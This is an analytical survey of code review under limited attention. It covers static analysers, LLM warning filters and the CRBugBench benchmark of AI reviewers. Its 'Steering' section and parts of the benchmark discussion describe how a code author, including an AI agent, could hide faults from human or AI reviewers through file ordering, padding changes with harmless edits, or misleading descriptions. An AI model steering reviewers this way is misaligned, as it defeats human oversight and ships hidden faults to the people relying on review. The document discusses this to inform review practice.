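# Automated and AI Code Reviewers as Aids to Human Reviewers with Limited Attention

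## Code review, limited attention and steering

In code review, programmers read a colleague's proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the main code. Reviewers look for faults, code that will be hard to maintain, and departures from the project's conventions. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. Microsoft, Google and open-source projects such as Android all use code review.

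A pull request is a proposed change that its author submits for review, usually with a title and a short description. The diff is the set of lines that the change adds, removes or alters. These lines are seldom all in one place, so the diff is divided into hunks, each a contiguous block of changed lines. GitHub and Gerrit, two widely used review platforms, group the hunks by file and list the files alphabetically. The reviewer scrolls through them, comments on particular lines, and then approves the change or asks for revisions. An approval covers the whole diff, even if the reviewer read only part of it.

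Software can do some of this reading. Static analysis inspects code automatically without running it, usually by fixed rules or logical inference. A risk model uses the record of past changes to estimate how likely a new one is to cause trouble, but it usually doesn't identify what the trouble would be. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or as an agent with tools, that reads the change and comments on it much as a colleague would. A finding is a single problem that a tool or a person reports.

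Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two bugs in a small Java program for *First Come First Served*, and these bugs show how static rules, language models and risk models differ. One is in a block of code that sets a shipping charge by country. The UK branch lacks the "break" command that should end it, so the program runs on into the default branch and doubles the charge. A static rule that looks for branches without a break finds this without any information about shipping. In the other bug, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount according to the documentation, but the code tests for levels greater than 2. Every line is legal Java, so finding the bug requires comparing the comment with the condition, which a language model can do and a generic rule can't. A risk model would detect neither bug, though it might give the file a high risk score if earlier changes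 to it had needed repair.

### Why attention is scarce

Programmers with AI tools now write code faster than their colleagues can review it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), provides the most detailed evidence. Its August version uses records on 718 firms from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams. Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks semi-autonomously) with firms that adopted them later or never. The comparison assumes that, without the agents, both groups would have followed parallel trends. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by closed tickets in the firms' task trackers, rose by too little to distinguish from zero, and the estimates rule out a rise of more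 than 12%. Chen and Stratton identify code review as the bottleneck, because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

The size of the increase depends on which version of the figures is used and which interval is measured. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports a 49% rise in the time from pull request to merge, alongside output figures that match the August version. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the 14 November update, which covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers and has higher figures. Time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%.

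Hiring more reviewers would be of limited help, because familiarity with the code takes time to build. According to Woodruff's account of the update, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, compared with 17.2% if reviewers had been chosen at random. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI reviewers, people still did most of the reviewing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find a similar bottleneck between writing software and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that even a large increase in AI effort makes up poorly for a shortage of human effort. In some places the pressure comes from company policy. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) follow a mid-sized firm that committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per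 engineer.

The evidence so far suggests that reviewers keep reading the code even when their workload grows. The November update shows no significant change in bug reports after adoption, and Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms shifted labour from coding (down 22.7%) to review (up 43.4%). Because of this evidence, Woodruff withdrew a claim made days earlier that most teams end up rubber-stamping, but cautioned that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

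*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI in the first quarter of 2024 and in the three quarters up to June 2026. Where no AI use was detected, the share of merged pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author held steady at about 80%. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. The review rate fell sharply among "fleet operators", the paper's term for 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter. Their rate fell from about 50% to under 30%, or to 40% in a constant panel of active repositories.

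The drop in comment density was much more widespread. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced attention, but some of the drop comes from the growth in code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as many lines, the rate would have fallen to 35%. The comment and code figures cover somewhat different sets of pull requests, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with reviewers writing about as many comments as before.

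The firms in the Harvard data showed the opposite pattern. According to Woodruff's summary, lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%, while comments per pull request rose by 38.6%. Perhaps this is because firms can require people to spend more hours on review, which open-source projects mostly can't do.

It is also unclear how much of the open-source trend is due to agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers from repositories without agent activity as a control group. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. This counts against the idea that reviewers become less careful because an agent joins their project. It counts less against AI as a general cause, since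 people may well write code with AI help in repositories where no agent opens pull requests.

### File order and change size

Reviewers with limited attention tend to give more of it to the files they see first. Fregnan and colleagues began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files later in the list tended to receive fewer comments (a correlation of −0.2). The pattern held after they accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters, and test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments anyway. However, later files could also receive fewer comments because they have fewer problems.

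They therefore ran an experiment, asking 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files without telling them that it contained the discount bug and the shipping bug. One group had the discount bug in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, and the other group had the reverse. Of the 56 people who had the discount bug first, 34 found it (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who had it last (36%). The odds of finding it, meaning the ratio of finders to non-finders, were 64% lower when it came last. Later papers tend to repeat this figure, sometimes as if it were a difference in probability. For the shipping bug, 52% found it when it came first and 43% when it came last, a gap that chance could easily produce. The evidence that position affects bug-finding therefore comes from one bug in one small exercise, with some support from the screen logs,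 which show that participants had the first file in view for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09.

Most participants said afterwards that position had not affected their chance of finding the bugs (72.6% for the discount bug and 76.4% for the shipping bug). Developers are warier when asked about order in general. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,355 developers from the same researchers' earlier work. In that survey, 63.9% were worried or unsure whether the default order makes them miss bugs, and only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best.

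Rahman and colleagues then tested whether a file's position is linked to latent bugs, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They label a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request to touch it includes a bug-fixing commit that changes it, and they identify these commits by words like "fix" or "error" in the message. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position had a latent bug. The difference is tiny (a Cohen's d of 0.044), and the label is very loose, since it marks more than half of all the files in the analysis as buggy. The comparison also mixes position with size, because only a change of at least thirty files has a thirtieth file. This is weak evidence that file order causes reviewers to miss bugs.

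Their result on size is more useful. Each additional file in a pull request is associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file receives a comment. Bug rates were above 60% for changes of two or three files, fell to 35.1% at ten files, and rose back above 59% for the largest changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, which is possible, but their data provide no test of this.

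*Does Order Matter?* cites earlier work in which 44.6% of reviewers did not follow alphabetical order, often starting instead with the largest diffs, the tests, or files that the pull request's description points to. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) searched GitHub comments for signs of such alternative orders, including one that starts with the largest diff. The change's author can influence these orders too, because they determine how large each diff is and what the description mentions.

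### Steering

Steering means influencing a reviewer's verdict by affecting which parts of a change get attention, with or without false statements. A human or AI author can, for example, rename files to change their order, as Fregnan and colleagues did to move a bug from the first file to the last. An author can also add files. If the 8.7% drop in odds per extra file is causal and compounds, ten extra files cut the odds of a comment on the faulty one by about 60%, even if all ten are harmless and correct.

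Code authors can also steer reviewers through the way they present a change. Fregnan and colleagues recommend that authors use the description, or comments on their own code, to show reviewers where the difficult parts are. That is good advice, but the same comments would work just as well to lead a reviewer to the easy parts. The one large change that Awan could trace to agents was a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. Awan counts this as better documentation, and it may be, but it also means more text from the author's side that a reviewer reads before or instead of the code.

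An agent that spreads its work over forty files and adds a tidy summary affects what reviewers read, even if nothing in its training favoured hiding faults. No code author in these studies tried to hide anything from a reviewer, so the studies don't show how much a deliberate author could hide.

### Measuring a tool that points

A tool that marks suspicious hunks may help a reviewer with limited attention, because it can direct them to a fault anywhere in the diff. Suppose a diff has 50 hunks, 2 of them faulty, and a tool flags 10 hunks, 1 of which is faulty. Its precision, the share of its findings that are real problems, is 1 in 10, or 10%. Its recall, the share of the real problems that it finds, is 1 in 2, or 50%. Ten hunks picked at random would average 4% precision and 20% recall, so the tool does much better than chance even though nine of its ten flags are false alarms.

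Many tools rank their findings, and a busy reviewer may stop after the first few. Recall@k is the share of known bugs that appear among the first k findings. If the faulty hunk comes third in the tool's list, recall@1 is zero, while recall@3 and recall@10 are both 50%. Companies that use these tools daily seldom know how many bugs a change contained, so they often report the action rate instead. This is the share of a tool's comments that are followed by a change to the code. If the author edits the code after four of the ten comments, the action rate is 40% but precision is still 10%. The action rate is higher because people also edit code in response to wrong or trivial comments.

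All these measures leave out what happens to the other 40 hunks, one of which is faulty. Before the tool ran, each hunk had a 4% chance of being faulty, and an unflagged hunk still has a 2.5% chance. A reviewer who reads the ten flagged hunks closely and skims the rest will miss that fault more often than one who had no tool and read everything with moderate care. Crowding out means that reviewers search unflagged code less because a tool has flagged other code. The author of a change may have less power to steer the reviewer's attention once a tool picks the hunks, but some of that power passes to whoever builds the tool, sets its thresholds or learns what it overlooks. It is an open question whether reviewers with such a tool catch more of the faults that matter or only different ones.

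## Static analysis warnings in code review

Static analysers commented on code changes well before language models did, and several large companies have published figures on how programmers respond to their warnings.

### How an analyser produces a warning

The simplest checkers search for a pattern. To find the earlier shipping bug, where the UK branch lacks its "break" command, a checker parses the program into a tree of statements and visits each branch. If a branch runs on into the next one, the checker issues a warning with a line number and a fixed message. But programmers sometimes leave out the break on purpose so that two cases can share code, and flagging every missing break raises false alarms about these. If the checker instead makes an exception wherever the programmer has left a comment, it misses any real bug that has a comment beside it.

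Other rules concern the order of operations. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) gives an example from Coverity, a company that in 2002 began selling a bug-finder from academic research. A lock keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and a program that acquires a lock must later release it. The checker finds the commands that acquire and release locks and follows the paths through the code. It warns if a path acquires a lock and never releases it, or acquires the same lock twice.

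Infer, Facebook's analyser, automatically computes a summary of what must be true before each procedure runs and what may be true afterwards. When it reaches a call to that procedure, it uses the summary instead of analysing the code again, which lets it trace faults across many files in a codebase of tens of millions of lines. For example, a procedure in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, requests a time value and immediately reads its length. Infer's summary of the procedure that supplies the value shows that the result may be null (no value) because of code several calls further down. Reading the length of null can crash the program, so Infer issues a warning at that line. Few reviewers would trace the full chain of 61 steps by hand.

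No analyser can determine exactly which states every program can reach, so all analysers approximate. When Infer can't establish whether a path is possible, it either warns and risks a false alarm or gives no warning and risks missing a fault. More computation reduces the number of such cases but can't eliminate them. The rate of false alarms also depends on the code. Facebook's engineers believed that less than 20% of Infer's warnings on their Android app were false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which leading open-source analysers, including Infer, had false alarm rates above 95% for null-pointer warnings in projects such as the Linux kernel.

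### How many false alarms programmers accept

Coverity usually accepted finding fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Bessey and colleagues report that a false alarm rate above 30% easily causes trouble, because people start to ignore the tool and miss true warnings too. The company aimed for less than 20% from its established checkers. Users tended to dismiss the tool altogether if roughly the first three warnings were wrong. These thresholds are the vendor's rules of thumb, based on sales trials and about 700 customers rather than experiments.

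Users also dismissed many true warnings. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array, and wouldn't be persuaded otherwise. Confusing warnings reduced trust in the tool as much as wrong ones did, so Coverity dropped some checkers whose results were hard to explain. For years it didn't report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, even though Bessey and colleagues say finding them was not too difficult. Customers could easily have taken the absence of these warnings as a sign that their code had no such errors.

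*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes a platform that posts warnings from about 30 analysers as comments in Google's review tool. Google counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer chose not to act on it, even if the warning was correct. A mistaken warning didn't count as one if the suggested edit made the code easier to read. Google's limit on effective false positives was 10% for warnings shown in review and essentially zero for warnings that stop a program from compiling.

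To enforce the limit, Google tracked the buttons that people clicked. Anyone could mark a comment as not useful, reviewers could ask the author to fix the problem, and authors could apply a suggested fix. The not-useful rate of an analyser was

not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix).

Google put an analyser on probation if its rate was 10% or more, and could switch it off if the rate was above 25%. By late 2014, the rate across all analysers was typically about 5%.

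This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the formula leaves out warnings that developers ignore without clicking anything, which are effective false positives by Google's own definition. On an average day Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings. Reviewers asked for a fix to 716 of them, and people marked 48 as not useful. Most of the others were on unchanged lines, which the review tool hid by default, and Google couldn't measure how many findings anyone saw. The clicks also undercount useful findings, because many developers fixed problems before a reviewer could click. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", which is a fair description.

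### Why timing matters

Facebook first ran Infer overnight on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team went through the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team then set Infer to comment on each change during review, and developers acted on over 70% of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

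Facebook's developers attributed the difference to the effort of switching tasks and to relevance. A programmer who gets a report about old code has to put aside the current task and recall how the other code works, while the author of a change under review already has it in mind. The right person to fix an old fault is also hard to find, since whoever wrote the code may have left the company, but a comment on a new change usually reaches the person who just introduced the problem. The comment has to arrive before the review is over, so Infer analyses only the modified code and what it affects, and the team aimed for an average of 15 to 20 minutes per change.

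Google's experience was similar. Only 35 of its developers ran FindBugs, a Java analyser, from the command line in 2014, and 20 of those ran it just once. That year, more than 18,000 people used Tricorder's button to request a fix for a style warning. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that peer pressure also helps, because the reviewer can see whether the author has ignored a warning.

Facebook's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The overnight list covered code already in use, and fixing such code can break something that works. Bessey and colleagues think it is reasonable to leave a known bug in code that nobody has touched in years. The overnight batch was also small. But the fix rate rose from nearly zero to 70%, and timing probably explains at least some of that increase.

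A higher action rate doesn't always mean a more valuable warning. Developers acted on only about half of Infer's concurrency warnings, but said they appreciated them because these errors are so hard to debug. For security problems, Facebook built a second analyser, Zoncolan, and routes its warnings by reliability. The most reliable appear on the change, less certain ones go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go on a list for specialists. Specialists will put up with more false alarms than an ordinary reviewer, so the company can keep warnings it would otherwise suppress. Over six months, these warnings led to action on 211 severe problems at review time and 122 from the list.

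### How developers reply to warnings

According to *Long Term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, a paper on Amazon's analyser CodeGuru, a low action rate shows that a rule has a problem but doesn't identify the cause, which may be false alarms or advice that nobody can use. The action rates that companies now publish for AI reviewers have the same limitation.

*Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews* (Cirisci, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined developers' replies to analyser comments to find out why developers ignore warnings. Developers rate fewer than 5% of analyser comments when asked to, but they reply to more than 15% of CodeGuru's comments. The researchers sampled 100 of these conversations, each with at least two people, and labelled each one.

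In 54 conversations, the developers accepted both the finding and the proposed fix. In another 14, they accepted the finding but rejected the fix or were confused about it. They rejected the finding as irrelevant in their context in 15 cases and said the tool was wrong in only 6. In the remaining 11, they were confused about the finding or discussed something else. In one exchange, CodeGuru recommended adding a time zone to a timestamp, the developer replied that it would make no difference in their system, and the reviewer did not pursue it. Warnings that are correct but not worth acting on may therefore be a bigger problem than false ones. However, the sample excludes the large majority of warnings, which developers fixed or ignored without commenting.

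The counts are also rough. Two experts labelling independently agreed on 78 of the 100 conversations. Claude 2.1, a language model from 2023, matched their final labels in 57. After reading Claude's explanations for the other 43, the experts were willing to change 31 of their labels, while Claude changed only 3 after seeing theirs. Cirisci and colleagues conclude that language models can be more accurate than human experts at this task. The experts may instead have given in to fluent explanations. In one example from the paper, the tool warned about time zones, but the developer and reviewer discussed only how to name restarted jobs. Claude classified this as accepting the finding but being confused about the fix, and the experts adopted that label, although "unrelated" seems to fit better.

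### Security analysers and known vulnerabilities

In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) tested five free analysers on known faults, which makes it possible to see what the analysers miss. They used 815 past changes to C and C++ projects that had contributed to 319 publicly reported vulnerabilities. For 697 of the changes, they could identify a faulty function, which they defined as one that both the original change and the later repair had modified.

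Flawfinder, which searches a program's text for risky code without compiling it, produced a warning in at least one faulty function in 52% of the changes, the best result for a single tool. The five tools together did so in 78%.

These figures count any warning in the vulnerable function, even if it was about a different problem. When the warning also had to match the vulnerability's broad class of weakness, Flawfinder's rate fell from 52% to 38%, CodeQL's from 46% to 11%, and Infer's from 33% to 6%. The researchers then examined 400 of the 7,564 warnings in faulty functions by hand. Only 7% pointed to the vulnerability, 76% had nothing to do with it, and the rest matched either the line or the problem but not both. Much of the 78% therefore comes from warnings about unrelated problems in the same function.

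Such a warning can still help if it leads a reviewer to read the function. Charoenwet and colleagues simulated reviewers reading changed functions in the usual order, alphabetical by file and then top to bottom, and in orders that put flagged functions first. In the usual order, a reviewer reads an average of 25% of the lines in changed functions before reaching a faulty one. Sorting by the number of CodeQL warnings per line cut this by 13%, to about 22%.

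They also measured what a reviewer would have covered after reading a quarter of the lines. The best ordering improved precision by 12% and recall by 5.7%. These are relative gains, so a recall of 50% would become about 53%, and they mark none of the recall gains as statistically significant. Flawfinder flagged the most faulty functions, but sorting by its number of warnings was among the worst orderings. It lowered recall by 8.6%, probably because the tool also flags so much harmless code.

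The simulation counts a vulnerability as found once the reviewer reaches the function containing it, but real reviewers do worse. Many participants in Fregnan and colleagues' study missed the discount bug even when it was in the first file.

In 22% of the changes, none of the five tools put a warning in a faulty function. Some of these faults were ordinary, such as a loop without a length check. In another case, a program failed to check security certificates properly. CodeQL had rules for this kind of fault, but some covered only OpenSSL functions, and the program used Windows functions.

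### Filtering warnings with language models

Language models can sort through warnings before a person sees them. Du and colleagues tested this at Tencent, a Chinese technology company whose in-house analyser is designed to miss few bugs, even if it raises many false alarms. They used 433 warnings from the company's advertising software about null pointers, division by zero and out-of-bounds array access. Tencent's staff had already judged 105 of them to be real bugs, so precision before filtering was 24%. The researchers tried each method with four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1.

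| Filter | Precision | Share of the 105 real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Plain prompt | 26–29% | 62–84% |
| Prompt with example warnings | 26–46% | 59–83% |
| Warning plus extensive surrounding code (LLM4SA) | 63–85% | 65–86% |
| Model combined with path analysis (LLM4PFA) | 83–93% | 75–88% |

Simply asking a model whether a warning was real barely improved precision and dismissed many real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, came from an overlapping group of researchers. It uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the supposed fault. The model then looks up the relevant code and assesses whether those conditions can all hold together. For example, if every path to a division first checks that the divisor isn't zero, the filter drops the division-by-zero warning.

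With Claude Opus 4, this method leaves about 111 of the 433 warnings, of which about 92 are real. At Tencent's estimate of ten minutes per warning, one round of checking would take under 19 hours instead of 72, but the filter would miss about 13 real bugs. It costs at most 12 cents per warning. Du and colleagues say companies expect a recall of at least 90%, which LLM4PFA didn't reach with any of the models, but they still think it could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual checking.

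Precision would probably be lower in daily use. The researchers excluded warnings with incomplete code and cases that staff couldn't settle, and they estimate that over 90% of warnings are false when these are included. If one warning in ten is real and the filter works equally well on all warnings, precision after filtering would be between 62% and 81%. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The warnings that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. People also find this kind of code hard to check.

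The models also explain their judgments. According to Du and colleagues, the explanations cut the time a person needs to check a warning from about ten minutes to three, and help even when they contain inaccuracies. Du and colleagues don't report whether people judged warnings as accurately at that speed. The Amazon experts' willingness to adopt Claude's labels is a reason to test people's accuracy with the explanations before relying on them.

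### Code without a warning

A hunk may have no warning because it has no fault, because no rule describes its fault, because the company has switched the rule off, or because a filter has discarded the warning. The reviewer sees the same thing in every case. Bessey and colleagues call "No Check = No Bug" the fundamental law of bug finding, meaning that a tool finds nothing where it doesn't look, as with the discount bug.

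It is not known how often analysers miss faults of this kind. The company studies counted responses to warnings, and the vulnerabilities that Charoenwet and colleagues used all belong to catalogued types. None of the studies observed how reviewers read unflagged code, so they provide no evidence for or against crowding out.

Programmers can also run many of these analysers themselves and rewrite a change until the warnings disappear. This usually improves the code, but a small rewording can hide a fault from the analyser. Charoenwet and colleagues found that some rules match such specific patterns that they miss vulnerabilities in code that deviates slightly, and the programmers in their data weren't trying to avoid detection.

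## How many bugs language-model reviewers find: benchmark results

Language models can find faults that static rules miss, such as the discount bug. Researchers measure how often models find such faults using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pull requests with known faults. They run an AI reviewer on each pull request and count how many of the known faults it reports.

### How an AI reviewer works and how a benchmark scores it

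The simplest AI reviewer makes a single call to a language model. The prompt contains the pull request's title, description and diff, with instructions on what to look for. The model returns a list of findings, each with a file, a line number and an explanation. Most newer reviewers are agents, in which a program runs the model in a loop. At each turn, the model can open a file, search the repository or run a command. An agent can therefore find code outside the diff that calls a changed function.

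Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, logged what ten models did in this loop. The agents usually began with the diff and the project's history. They spent 75% of their turns in a review reading and searching code and only 8% running it, although running code can settle questions that reading can't. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build the program and showed that a required file was missing from the finished package.

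The agent finishes by listing its findings, most severe first. A second language model, the judge, then compares each finding with a description of the known bug to determine whether both describe the same problem. Word matching wouldn't work because two descriptions of the same bug can use entirely different words. If a match appears among the first five findings, the task counts towards recall@5.

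### CRBugBench

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published the CRBugBench benchmark in October 2026. The paper's title refers to a "lights-off" software factory, where AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the author fixed it. In the other half, the bug escaped review and somebody reported it later. To trace these later-reported bugs to their source, the researchers looked up which earlier pull request had last edited the lines changed by the fix. That pull request may only have tidied the lines rather than introduced the bug, so a language model checked each pairing of bug and pull request and discarded the doubtful ones. The researchers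 then examined 40 bugs from both halves by hand and judged 37 to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected with the material available.

The agent gets a copy of the repository as it stood before the change, with all later history removed, and nobody tells it that the change contains a bug. Three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judge every finding by majority vote. On 40 sample reviews, the panel agreed closely with the researchers' labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

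The best agent was Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Its top five findings included the known bug in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. The table shows average scores across the two halves of the open-source benchmark for six of the ten models.

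| Model | Findings per review | Bug in first finding | Bug in top three | Bug in top five | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 25% | 32% | 33% | $0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 47% | 48% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 37% | 53% | 56% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 54% | 57% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 63% | 72% | $2.97 |

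Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, recall@5 rose by 24 percentage points but recall@1 by only 6. Part of the gain in recall@5 comes from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 wrote about two findings per review, so it rarely had a fourth or fifth that could count toward recall@5. Opus 5 finds more bugs, but a person has to read nearly three times as many findings to get the full benefit.

The agents ranked their findings fairly well. Across the models, 89% of the findings that matched known bugs were among the top three. This makes the ranking look better than it was, since most of the models wrote only two or three findings per review. Opus 5 wrote about six, and roughly 82% of the bugs it found in its top ten were in its top three. A reviewer who read only Opus 5's top three findings would still miss more than a third of the known bugs.

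Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because they built the benchmark from 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that human reviewers had missed. They note that they found the two kinds in almost equal numbers when collecting the data, but that ratio depends on their filters and leaves out bugs that nobody has reported yet.

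The 82.1% combines two separate sets of results for 1,000 bugs. Humans get credit for all 500 bugs caught before the merge, and the agent adds 64.2% of the other 500. No human in the study read an agent's review. A real team could catch fewer bugs if reviewers dismissed correct findings, or if the findings led them to search the rest of the code less (crowding out).

The same caution applies to the kinds of bugs each side catches. Humans did relatively better on maintainability problems and worse on severe bugs, but this may be partly a selection effect. People often don't report minor bugs that slip through review, so the bugs that humans missed probably include an unusually large share of severe ones.

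### Which bugs the agents miss

Yang and colleagues fitted a regression to separate the factors associated with missed bugs. It estimates an odds ratio for each factor, which is the number that multiplies the odds of detection when that factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Odds ratio | Chance of detection, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| Diff larger by one standard deviation (changed lines, log scale) | 0.591 | 37% |
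| One more kind of change in the diff, such as tests or build settings | 0.795 | 44% |
| Bug visible in the diff itself | 2.621 | 72% |

Agents also did worse on pull requests that fix an earlier bug than on those that add a feature (odds ratio 0.521). Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent mainly checks whether the fix works and checks less for what else it might break. Severe bugs were easier to find, while usability bugs were harder to find. Programming language and repository size made no clear difference.

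AI reviewers seem to do worse on large changes, as Rahman and colleagues found human reviewers do, so padding a change with harmless edits may help someone steer both away from a fault. Both results are associations, though, and neither team tested the effect of adding padding to a given change.

On the company's private code, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, and many required knowledge of how the wider system works. But this difference explains only about a fifth of the gap. Another possible cause is that the models had seen some of the open-source projects, including the later bug fixes, during training, while they can't have seen the private code. The open-source figures may therefore overstate how well a reviewer would do on a company's own software.

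When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Agents opened that file in 95.6% of runs, wrote a finding about it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. Even Opus 5, which commented on the right file in 91.9% of runs, diagnosed the bug in only 75%. A finding that misdiagnoses the bug may still help by drawing a person to the right file, as with the misdirected warnings in Charoenwet and colleagues' simulation, but such findings earn no credit on CRBugBench.

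In a few cases the agents accepted a misleading account of the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition did not do what the pull request's description and a code comment said it was supposed to do, but every model endorsed the condition. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the same file against it.

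In the Selenium task, as with the discount bug, the code contradicted its documentation, but the models seem to have taken the documentation as evidence that the code was right. The Selenium author apparently didn't mean to mislead anyone, but a dishonest author could write a similar description on purpose, and the researchers warn that trusting descriptions too readily creates a security risk.

### Asking for more findings

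The Copilot tool's standard instructions encourage the model to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues compared them with a prompt that asks for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity. With the comprehensive prompt, recall@5 rose by 5.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, at about 10% higher cost, and by 5.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, at a similar cost. Under the standard instructions, the models had evidently left out some real bugs that they had detected or nearly detected, so the wording of the prompt partly determines which bugs a human reviewer sees.

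The comprehensive prompt barely changed Opus 5's recall@5, which rose 0.3 points for bugs caught before the merge and fell 1.8 points for those found later, but findings per review rose from about six to ten. Opus 5 already writes long reviews by default, so the extra findings mostly ranked below fifth.

Running several agents on the same change found more bugs but cost more. The best arrangement pooled five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised recall@5 by 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost.

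With the comprehensive prompt, Opus 4.8 wrote 62% more findings on one half of the benchmark and 76% more on the other. CRBugBench records whether any of them matched the known bug, but not whether the others were correct, so it can't show whether the extra findings are worth a reviewer's time.

### Human comments as an answer key

Many benchmarks measure precision by treating the comments that human reviewers left on a pull request as the full list of its problems. A real bug that the humans missed therefore counts as a false alarm when an AI reviewer reports it.

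*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compares ChatGPT's reviews with 447 comments in which human reviewers asked for improvements to 179 pull requests in Java and Python projects. Reviewing the same files, ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the human in 45 cases (10%), or 103 (23%) if partial matches count. It also wrote 1,189 comments that matched no human comment.

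The researchers read 292 of these extra comments and could assess 269. They judged 43% meaningful, 25% not meaningful, and 32% generic, such as requests to double-check the change. In one meaningful comment, ChatGPT pointed out a bug that the human reviewers had missed in Certbot, a program that renews security certificates for websites. The new code was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names if they became too long, one for successful renewals and one for failures. Instead, it stored the shortened list of failures under the name of the list of successes.

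About 8% of ChatGPT's 1,290 comments matched the human comments. If about 40% of the rest were also worth making, then around 45% of all the comments were worthwhile. The 45% figure has its own weakness, because two researchers from outside the project classed a comment as "meaningful" if they thought a developer should at least consider it.

Measuring recall against human comments also distorts the result. Of the 447 comments in the study, 266 asked for refactoring, or rewriting code without changing what it does. One reviewer wanted "time" in a name changed to "duration". An AI reviewer that doesn't suggest this change gets a lower recall score, even though it hasn't missed a bug.

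The 10% figure is weak evidence about current tools because Crupi and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old, and showed it one file at a time. When they also gave it the other changed files and the files those import, it did worse, matching 4% of the human comments and approving 56% of the pull requests without raising any issue. The problem with the answer key applies to any model, and it probably matters more for strong ones, since they have more to report that humans missed.

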